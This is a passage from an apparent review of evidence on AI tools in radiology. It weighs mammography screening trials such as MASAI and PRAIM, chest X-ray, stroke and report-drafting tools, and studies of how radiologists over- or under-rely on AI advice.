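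The January 2026 press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), sounds more certain than the trial paper. It announces a 12% reduction in diagnoses in the years after screening, but that is the difference between 82 cases and 93, which could easily be chance. The claim about aggressive cancers rests on 43 cases against 59, a ratio of 0.73 with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions. The pattern is encouraging because every count was lower with AI, but the trial was too small to confirm any one reduction.

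Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but the bottom rows of the table make it harder to interpret. Two randomly chosen groups of 53,000 women should contain about the same number of tumours, yet over the whole follow-up doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, leaving an unexplained excess of 65.

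Some of the 65 are probably cancers that the standard group also had and that would be found at its next screening round or later. Finding those early could benefit patients. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime, so she gets unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Chance may account for a few. All of them count as successes in the sensitivity figure. If none of the 65 mattered and they were excluded, the AI group's sensitivity would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and about half of the improvement would disappear.

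Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Many in situ cancers never spread, so they are central to arguments about overdiagnosis. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts, however, 12 were of the highest grade and none was of the lowest. Screening with AI found more invasive cancers of the slowest-growing grade than screening without it (100 against 67), but also more triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type (16 against 6). Most of the extra small invasive tumours measured 11 to 20 mm, so the software was not finding only tiny ones.

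The next screening round should help show whether AI mostly brings diagnoses forward. If it does, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round. Nobody has yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Showing that would take more women and much longer follow-up.

It is uncertain how well the result applies outside southwest Sweden. The trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of one program. Of the 16 radiologists who read the mammograms, 11 read more than 5,000 screening mammograms a year and 14 had more than five years' experience. These radiologists also recall only about 2% of women, a rate well below that of the first readers in Google's British study. The trial did not record ethnicity. Because it tested sorting, marking and instructions together, it does not show whether a hospital that used only the marks would get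 the same benefit.

### Germany's study without randomisation

PRAIM, a German study of Vara's software, included more than four times as many women as MASAI but did not randomise them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the radiologist where to look. Two radiologists still read every mammogram.

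Radiologists found 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, and their recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

Those figures depend heavily on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer or their ordinary one, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist when they chose. Some routinely cleared all the normal-tagged mammograms quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four views at once for part of the study, and because colleagues found it easier to discuss a suspicious case if they had all used the same software.

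Comparisons of mammograms read with and without AI can be badly distorted if the software's tags influence which ones are read with AI. In an invented example, a radiologist has 1,000 mammograms, six of them with cancer. The software tags 600 as normal, and all six cancers are among the other 400. If the radiologist reads the 600 with AI and the 400 without, the AI group has no cancers and the other group has 15 per 1,000, even if the software has not changed how the radiologist reads.

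PRAIM's actual imbalance was milder. The software tagged 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the other group. The researchers still called the bias severe and abandoned their planned analysis. Their new analysis gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, based on which radiologists read them and whether the software tagged them as normal.

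Without the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a much smaller gap. The uncorrected recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without, so AI appeared to increase recalls by 16%. After the correction, AI reduced recalls slightly.

In one of several checks on their method, the researchers looked for an effect where there should have been none and found a difference of only 0.8%. These are good checks, but weighting can correct only for differences the study recorded. For instance, a radiologist might have noticed something odd on an untagged mammogram and moved to the ordinary viewer for its zoom. That would put more cancers and recalls into the group without AI, making AI look worse at detection and better on recalls than it was.

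The safety net gives more direct evidence. It alerted radiologists 2,233 times after they had cleared a mammogram. They reconsidered in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to cancers.

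Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. In situ cancers made up 0.6 of the one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. PRAIM's first results did not include interval cancers, so they could not show whether the extra detections prevented any later diagnoses.

### Other studies of breast screening

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program judged the same 55,581 mammograms, so the researchers could calculate which cancers any pair would have found. One radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, 4% more than the 250 found by two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

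In South Korea, as in the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) compared breast radiologists' decisions with and without AI software that marks suspicious areas, for 24,543 women in the Korean national screening programme. The radiologists found 140 cancers with the software and 123 without it, and recalled about the same number of women. These results are preliminary, and the final ones, linked to the national cancer register, are due after 2026, according to *The AI-STREAM Study* (Research Communities by Springer Nature).

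Other programmes kept both radiologists and added AI as an extra reader. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) report in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* that this approach found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women in a Hungarian rollout. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which made the software. In the British GEMINI study, radiologists saw the AI's opinion only when it flagged a woman they had not recalled. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports 1,345 additional reviews, most of which took under 30 seconds, and 55 extra recalls. An extra reader takes little time per case, but it adds work, whereas MASAI's arrangement reduced it.

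Comparisons with an earlier period tend to show larger gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women after screening began using AI, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with AI, against 5.7 in matched women screened earlier, but the recall rate was higher and the workload did not fall. Staff, machines and the women who attend can all change between the two periods, so the effects of those changes can be wrongly attributed to AI.

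*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled results separately by study design. Across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, radiologists using AI found 1.13 times as many cancers, but the confidence interval was wide (0.83 to 1.55). In five studies without randomisation, the ratio was 1.22, with a narrower interval (1.08 to 1.37). The reviewers note that bias would produce this pattern of larger and more precise gains in the weaker designs.

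That warning is fair, but it doesn't apply to MASAI, which was the only one of the three trials with random assignment and had the largest gain. The three trials also used AI differently. In MASAI the AI score shaped how a radiologist looked at the mammogram, whereas in ScreenTrustCAD the software acted as a separate reader. A screening programme can learn little about either use from an average of the two results.

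### Leaving the normal mammograms unread

In all of these studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. There is less evidence on skipping that reading when AI tags a mammogram as normal. PRAIM recalculated its results as if no radiologist had read the normal-tagged mammograms. Radiologists' reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But 20 of 1,679 cancers would have been missed. Radiologists in the AI group had found those 20 despite the normal tag.

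This was calculated from mammograms that radiologists had already read. The calculation assumes that they would read the remaining mammograms the same way, even though each would be much more likely to show cancer.

A prospective trial in *Nature Medicine* came closer to real practice. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the trial tested a strategy in which software removed low-risk examinations from human reading. Among 31,301 women, the strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The trial was paired, meaning the same women's images went through both the AI strategy and the standard one. This design works well for counting the cancers each strategy finds, but it cannot show what happens over the years when only software clears a woman's images.

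### Beyond the breast

Outside breast screening, the trials are smaller and the results more mixed, even for the same kind of image.

*AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population* (Nam et al., 2023) reports a Korean trial that randomly assigned 10,476 people having a health check to have their chest X-rays read with or without AI. Radiologists found nodules that needed follow-up in 31 people with AI and 13 without it. Eight of the 31 had lung cancer, compared with none of the 13. These numbers are small, and the trial did not establish that anyone lived longer, but finding such nodules in more than twice as many people is a substantial effect.

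Hwang and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from AI in a randomised emergency department trial, *Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*. Among 3,576 patients with acute breathing symptoms, doctors' sensitivity for acute chest disease was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without, and the false alarm rates were also nearly the same. The two trials' results may differ because a small nodule on a healthy person's X-ray is easy to overlook, so a marker can help. In a breathless patient, the difficulty is often deciding what a visible shadow means, and the doctor already has the symptoms to go on. Neither trial tested this explanation.

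Triage tools are meant to get urgent patients treated sooner, so the right measure is time to treatment. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) studied software from Viz.ai that looks for blocked brain arteries on CT scans and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four hospitals in Houston switched it on at randomly chosen times. Among the 243 patients whose clots doctors removed, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival when the software was on. The difference matters because brain tissue dies by the minute during a stroke.

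Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations*, compared radiologists' work with and without a program that moved probable brain bleeds up the queue. Neither their accuracy nor their reporting time improved with the program. Radiologists rarely get a head CT seriously wrong, and a busy hospital may already read emergency head scans within minutes. The program also only reordered the queue, while the Viz.ai software alerted the people who treat the patient.

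The best-known evidence on fractures is a reader study by Guermazi and colleagues (2022), *Improving Radiographic Fracture Recognition Performance and Efficiency Using Artificial Intelligence*, in which 24 doctors from several specialties read 480 X-ray examinations with and without Gleamer's BoneView. Their sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% with the tool, and their specificity did not fall. That is a good result for a test set, but no patient's treatment depended on their readings.

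*AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that AI software found 55 brain aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, that radiologists had missed, increasing the number detected by 39%. Sensitivity was 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for the radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) presents the finding, announced in September 2026, as real-world evidence that AI can help radiologists.

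The published percentages fit a total of 195 aneurysms, of which radiologists found 140 and the software 165. The software found 55 that the radiologists missed, and 140 plus 55 is exactly 195, so the total appears to leave out any aneurysms that both missed. That would make both sensitivities too high. The figures also imply about 46 false alarms from the software and 11 from the radiologists. A radiologist would achieve the 39% gain by accepting every correct flag and rejecting every wrong one. Many aneurysms never burst, so, as with in situ breast cancers, it is unclear whether finding more of them helps patients.

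### Draft reports

The main promised benefit of AI tools that draft radiology reports is saving time. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues (2025), *Value of Using a Generative AI Model in Chest Radiography Reporting*, five radiologists took about 34 seconds on average to read a chest X-ray without an AI draft and 20 seconds with one, about 40% less.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, found a smaller effect in a hospital. They studied a drafting model that the US hospital group Northwestern Medicine had built for itself, comparing 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft and the same number reported without one between late 2023 and spring 2024. Average documentation time fell from 189 seconds to 160, or 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy. The saving may be smaller because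 the measured time in a hospital also includes work a draft cannot speed up, such as looking at older images. The study was not randomised, and drafting models have improved since then.

Drafts could also reduce errors, as Aidoc claimed for First Read on 30 November 2026. In the blinded review described earlier, specialists agreed with 97.0% of the CT reports written with the software and 94.5% of those written without it, according to Imaging Technology News. On chest X-rays, they found discrepancies likely to matter to the patient in 3.3% of reports written with First Read and 4.8% of those without. The gap was wider on CT, at one fewer such discrepancy for every 50 scans.

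The company released the result itself. Blinding the reviewers to the software's role prevents them from favouring it, but does not make the two sets of reports comparable. If radiologists could choose when to use the draft, or if some used it far more than others, the comparison has the same problem as PRAIM, because they might have used it on easier scans, or better radiologists might have used it more. The 4.4% rate for CT without the software is also rather high compared with the pooled studies of second readings. The mix of scans and the definition of "serious" may explain that, but a randomised comparison would remove the doubt.

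The FDA gave First Read breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up review, for drafting chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The larger improvement in the company's study was on CT.

### Which tools have trial evidence

The table sets out the main studies, with the strongest designs first.

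| Study | Job of the tool | Design and size | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: Gommers and colleagues, Hernström and colleagues | Sorting and marking mammograms | Randomised, 105,934 women | Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without; non-inferior |
| Nam and colleagues | Marking nodules on chest X-rays | Randomised, 10,476 people at a health check | Nodules needing follow-up | 31 with AI, 13 without |
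| Hwang and colleagues | Marking chest X-rays in an emergency department | Randomised, 3,576 patients | Sensitivity and false alarms | No difference |
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Alerting stroke teams | Randomised by hospital, 243 patients | Time from arrival to treatment | About 11 minutes shorter |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replacing one of two mammogram readers | Paired, 55,581 women | Cancers found | 261 with AI, 250 without |
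| AI-STREAM: Chang and colleagues | Marking mammograms for a single reader | Paired, 24,543 women | Cancers found | 140 with AI, 123 without |
| PRAIM: Eisemann and colleagues | Tagging normal mammograms, alerts for missed cancers | Not randomised, 463,094 women | Cancers found and recalls | 17.6% more cancers, 2.5% fewer recalls, after correction |
| Savage and colleagues | Moving probable brain bleeds up the queue | Prospective, not randomised | Accuracy and reporting time | No improvement |
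| Huang and colleagues | Drafting X-ray reports | Not randomised, 23,960 X-rays | Documentation time | 15.5% shorter |
| Aidoc's First Read study | Drafting CT and chest X-ray reports | Blinded review, more than 20,000 reports | Important discrepancies | CT: 2.4% with AI, 4.4% without |
| Guermazi and colleagues | Marking fractures | Reader study, 480 examinations | Sensitivity | 75.2% with AI, 64.8% without |

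Software that sorts and marks mammograms has the best evidence, and ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* mentions further randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Some screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark have already adopted AI, mainly because they are short of staff. Randomised trials of marking software for chest X-rays have had mixed results, so a hospital should look at the trial whose patients are most like its own. Triage tools have one good result in stroke, but it does not apply to a program that only reorders a worklist.

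Fracture tools and drafting tools have been tested mainly in reader studies and non-randomised comparisons. The evidence for programs that check a whole examination for many conditions, such as RADAR, comes from stored scans, so the software could not help or mislead the radiologist responsible for the patient.

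## Do radiologists catch the mistakes of the AI they work with?

Hospitals that use AI tools of uncertain accuracy usually offer the reassurance that a radiologist checks the output. A mediocre tool does little harm if radiologists catch nearly all of its mistakes, but otherwise its own accuracy matters a great deal. In breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers, but a trial's totals don't show which of the software's mistakes they corrected and which they adopted.

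### What the check has to achieve

Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a radiologist reading alone would find 80 of them while an AI tool reading alone would find 70. If their misses are independent, the radiologist finds 80% of the cases the tool flags and 80% of those it misses.

| | Found among the 70 the tool flags | Found among the 30 it does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without the tool | 56 | 24 | 80 |
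| Radiologist accepts every correct flag | 70 | 24 | 94 |
| Radiologist dismisses half of the extra flags | 63 | 24 | 87 |
| Same, and finds only half of the unflagged cases | 63 | 15 | 78 |

The tool's whole benefit is the 14 patients it flags whom the radiologist would have missed. A sceptical radiologist loses half of that benefit. In the last row, the radiologist also looks less carefully at images with no flag and finds two fewer patients than without the tool.

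So a tool that is worse than an expert can help or harm, depending on who uses it. The tool's accuracy also matters. If the radiologist behaves as in the last row, a tool that finds 75 of the 100 leaves the total at 80, and one that finds 80, as many as the radiologist does alone, raises it to 82.

Assuming that the radiologist and the tool make independent errors is generous, because a faint tumour is hard for both to detect. If the tool flagged only five of the radiologist's 20 misses instead of 14, accepting every flag would bring the number of tumours found to 85. The example also leaves out false alarms, which the radiologist has to recognise and dismiss.

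### Wasting good advice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how radiologists combine their own opinion with an AI's. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with nothing else, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. They gave the probability of each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

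The software, an academic program from 2019 called CheXpert, had an AUC of 0.85 on the two main findings, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of radiologist and software would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the software's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the software's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

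Radiologists' average performance did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. They did better with the software when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a standard model of how people revise a belief, written in log odds (the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

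new log odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own log odds)

Someone who reasoned perfectly would give full weight to their own assessment (*d* = 1) and to whatever the AI's evidence added to it (*b* = 1). The estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, a bias called automation neglect.

Giving the AI's opinion too little weight can't by itself make radiologists worse, because they still move in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from radiologists also treating the software's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray.

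An invented case shows how that goes wrong. A finding is present in 10% of patients. The radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 20% chance that this patient has it. The software, responding to the same shadow, gives 50%. If nothing else were known about the patient, that would multiply the odds by nine. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the software's estimate may add no information. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist's estimate still rises to about 34%. The median radiologist in the study treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above one third. The patient therefore gets a follow-up that the radiologist, working alone, would rightly not have ordered.

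The setting was artificial, but the study's radiologists agreed with the expert panel about as often as the hospital radiologists did in the original readings. Paying some of the study's radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. The reference standard was expert opinion, so the study can't establish how many patients actually had the disease.

### Following bad advice

Experiments with mammograms have mostly found automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output when their own judgment would have been better. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists suggested scores on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, the radiologists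 were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

Those figures compare good advice with bad advice. They don't show how the same people would have done with no advice, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy the software.

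Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again six weeks later with software from Lunit. The researchers had picked cases the software got wrong. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. The fall in the worked example was smaller, from 80% to 50%.

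A fall of 32 percentage points on 14 cancers means that a typical reader missed four or five more of them. The test set also held 26 cancers that the software had correctly marked, and readers would have needed to gain about 17 points on those to offset the loss.

The readers' eyes moved less on the cancers that the software had missed, at 0.44 fixations per second against 0.47 unaided. That change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so they may have looked at some of the tumours and then decided they were not cancer.

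The study is small. Every reader did the AI round second, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in real screening. The size of the effect is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice. But the readers were experienced, and with the AI they missed cancers they had found without it.

By contrast, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the team concluded that software makers should concentrate on avoiding misses, since readers can dismiss a false flag. But dismissing flags takes time. Cases with no prompts took a median of 25 seconds to read, and cases with four or more took 34.

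Less experienced readers are worse at dismissing false flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment, nine readers looked at brain scans in which software had marked normal vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the software and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings.

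Wrong AI advice can also change how a doctor manages a patient even when the doctor reads the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026) gave residents (radiologists in training) wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents still chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate.

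AI advice can still improve accuracy overall, even when some of it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback. At those rates, a tool that is right more than about a quarter of the time improves average accuracy. Students lost 9.6 points after wrong feedback, so for them the tool would have to be right about 42% of the time. Real tools are right far more often than that. However, the gains and losses fall on different patients, and some of those who lose would have been diagnosed correctly without the AI.

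Eye-tracking evidence is consistent with this. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and had a higher AUC with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on the areas the software had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the flag is in the right place but is dangerous when the tumour is elsewhere.

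Radiologists underused the AI on chest X-rays and overused it on mammograms, and one likely reason is the form of the advice. The chest program gave a probability for each finding, while the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a finished answer on the scale they had to report. The mammography researchers also planted or selected the AI's errors, which is the right way to measure automation bias but makes it hard to observe radiologists neglecting its advice. No experiment has tested these explanations directly.

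### In a working hospital

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied real diagnoses by 389 radiologists on 117,063 scans in an American hospital system. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospitals introduced software that looks for lung clots on CT scans. It moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and shows the radiologist an orange alert with a heat map.

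Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then stayed about the same.

The second figure need not mean that radiologists rubber-stamp the tool's all-clears, because a careful radiologist would also agree with most of them. If one scan in ten shows a clot, and the tool has the 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity that a pooled analysis found for such software, about 98% of its all-clears are correct.

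The fall from 30% to 12% is harder to interpret. Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave both possibilities open because nobody independently established which patients had clots. Death rates barely changed after the rollout, but a few missed clots among so many patients would have little effect on them.

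Radiologists also varied widely around these averages. After years of use, some rejected half of the clots that the software flagged and others accepted nearly all of them. Women were six percentage points less likely than men to override a flag. Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the flags most often, at 91%. Those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed 81% of the time, presumably because the first group ignored the software and the second examined it closely. When a hospital promises patients that a radiologist checks the output, how thorough that check is depends on which radiologist they get.

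### Which radiologists gain

If hospitals knew which radiologists benefit from AI, they could give it only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for predictors of benefit among 140 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, across 15 findings. Years of experience, a chest specialty and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who gained. Weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones, which surprised people who expected AI to narrow the gap between them. Whether the AI was right did matter, because its errors made radiologists perform worse on all findings taken together.

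Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill without AI on one set of cases and their improvement with AI on another, which avoids a common error in such comparisons. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will look weak, and will then seem to improve with it because bad luck rarely repeats. When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but spurious link between low skill and benefit from AI.

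Martin (2026) has since partly corrected their result in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. He analysed all 227 radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's confidence matches their accuracy. When he considered both traits together, less accurate radiologists and better-calibrated ones each gained more from AI. Better-calibrated radiologists may gain more because they know when they are likely to be wrong and should take advice.

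The differences are slight. Radiologists disagreed with the expert panel on 9.9% of judgments without AI and 9.4% with it. A radiologist whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more, and one whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 more. When Martin restricted the analysis to 140 radiologists, roughly the group Yu and colleagues had studied, neither accuracy nor calibration had a statistically significant link to the gain. These results justify revising the claim that skill doesn't matter, but they are too weak to decide who should have the software.

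### Losing the skill to check

Radiologists can correct a tool only if they can read images without it, and regular use might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy in Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared procedures done without AI before and after centres began using AI for others. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

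The study compared 795 colonoscopies done before AI was introduced with 648 done afterwards on different patients. Once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may not be typical. The fall varied greatly between centres, as The Hospitalist reports, and some measures did not fall at all. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 0.22 advanced adenomas before and 0.28 after. They found cancer in 0.8% of all patients before and 1.2% after, but these were only six and eight cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats results of this kind as a reason for further research rather than a demonstrated harm.

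The number from colonoscopy doesn't carry over to radiology. A doctor doing a colonoscopy steers the camera and misses anything that never comes into view, while a radiologist has the whole image and can go back to it. But the habit of searching less when a machine is also searching, which the eye-tracking studies recorded within a single session, may carry over. A proper test would have radiologists read a fixed set of images without AI before their department adopts it, and a comparable set, also without AI, some years later. If they lost skill in the same proportion as the Polish doctors, the radiologist in the worked example would find 63 of the 100 patients instead of 80 when the software was down.

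Residents are a separate worry because they may never build the skill. In an editorial accompanying the British eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asked for particular care in preparing them.

### Does it help to read first?

An experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives little support to the obvious remedy of making radiologists form an opinion before they see the software's, though he calls this the cheapest available protection in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026).

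AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI advice that Pesapane's team had shifted by one category in 30% of cases. When the radiologists saw the advice before reading the mammogram, they followed the wrong suggestion in 36.1% of those cases. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct first reading for the wrong suggestion in 33.9%. In the chest X-ray experiment, one group of radiologists read every case without AI and then again with it, and they did not clearly improve either. Reading without AI first also loses most of the time the software might have saved.

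A firmer rule would let the software add to the radiologist's findings but not remove any. The 80 patients in the worked example would then be safe, and the number of cancers found could rise but not fall. The extra-reader arrangement in the British GEMINI study came close to this. Such a rule can't reduce false alarms or save reading time, however.

Heat maps helped more in the Milan experiment. When the software also showed which part of the breast had driven its score, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often, in 17.8% of cases with the AI first and 17.2% with it second. But they always read with heat maps last, after seeing the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the advice, so if the heat maps still reflected the software's original reading, they would have contradicted it. When the software makes a real mistake, its heat map agrees with the mistake,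 and Pesapane himself warns that such a map can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Telling radiologists how often the tool is wrong

Warnings about error rates have not worked well. The sonographers' review cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Before their own experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the software's accuracy figures and 50 example cases with its output, then tested them on the instructions. Only 16% then thought the software was inaccurate, and as a group they still used it badly.

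Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The radiologists who read the chest X-rays were shown probabilities, and the middling ones were those that misled them. A probability helps only if radiologists know how much information it adds to what they already have.

That points towards hiding the software's output when it is unsure. A similar approach was presented at the society's meeting around the start of December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, reports that readers had a mean sensitivity of 95% on mammograms when a display showed them how reliable the AI's interpretation was, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. However, only 71% of the all-clears given with ordinary AI were correct, so the test must have contained a high proportion of cancers, and gains this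 large are unlikely in screening.

If the software hides its output when it is unsure, radiologists may take the blank screen to mean that nothing is there. The British readers missed cancers this way, so the display has to distinguish "no opinion" from "nothing found". Hiding output also works only if the software reports low confidence when it is wrong, which many of the chatbots in the second Radiology's Last Exam did not do.

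### Splitting the cases

Agarwal and colleagues went further, concluding that radiologists and the software should mostly handle separate cases. They calculated the best way to divide X-rays for one finding, airspace opacity (a shadow where the lung should contain air), valuing a radiologist's reading at $10. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, a radiologist should read 51% of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the software should decide the rest alone. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, this division led to fewer serious errors and saved about half of the reading cost.

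The calculation covers a single finding, but a chest X-ray can show dozens, and a radiologist who opens the image to check for one might as well look for the others. The calculation also depends on the software's high-confidence results being correct, which a hospital would have to confirm for its own patients.

When cases are split between radiologists and software, radiologists usually get the ones where the two are most likely to disagree. This can be a poor choice because, as Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, a radiologist's extra knowledge is useful only if it could change what happens to the patient. For example, if missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should treat anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of having it. If the software gives a patient a 60% chance and a radiologist would lower that to 30%,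 the patient gets treated either way. The radiologist's time is much better used on a patient at 20% whom they would put at 10%, because that would change the decision.

Researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays and five radiologists. When they counted a false alarm as five times worse than a miss, the radiologist's reading could not have changed the decision in 97.4% of the cases where radiologist and software disagreed most. When they counted the two errors equally, the share was 11.2%. A hospital therefore can't decide which images need a radiologist until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

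## What is the case for using a tool before it matches experts?

People who want hospitals to use AI tools before the tools match radiologists mainly point out that many patients wait weeks for a radiologist and some never get one. Radiologists don't consistently catch a tool's mistakes, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it.

### Too few radiologists

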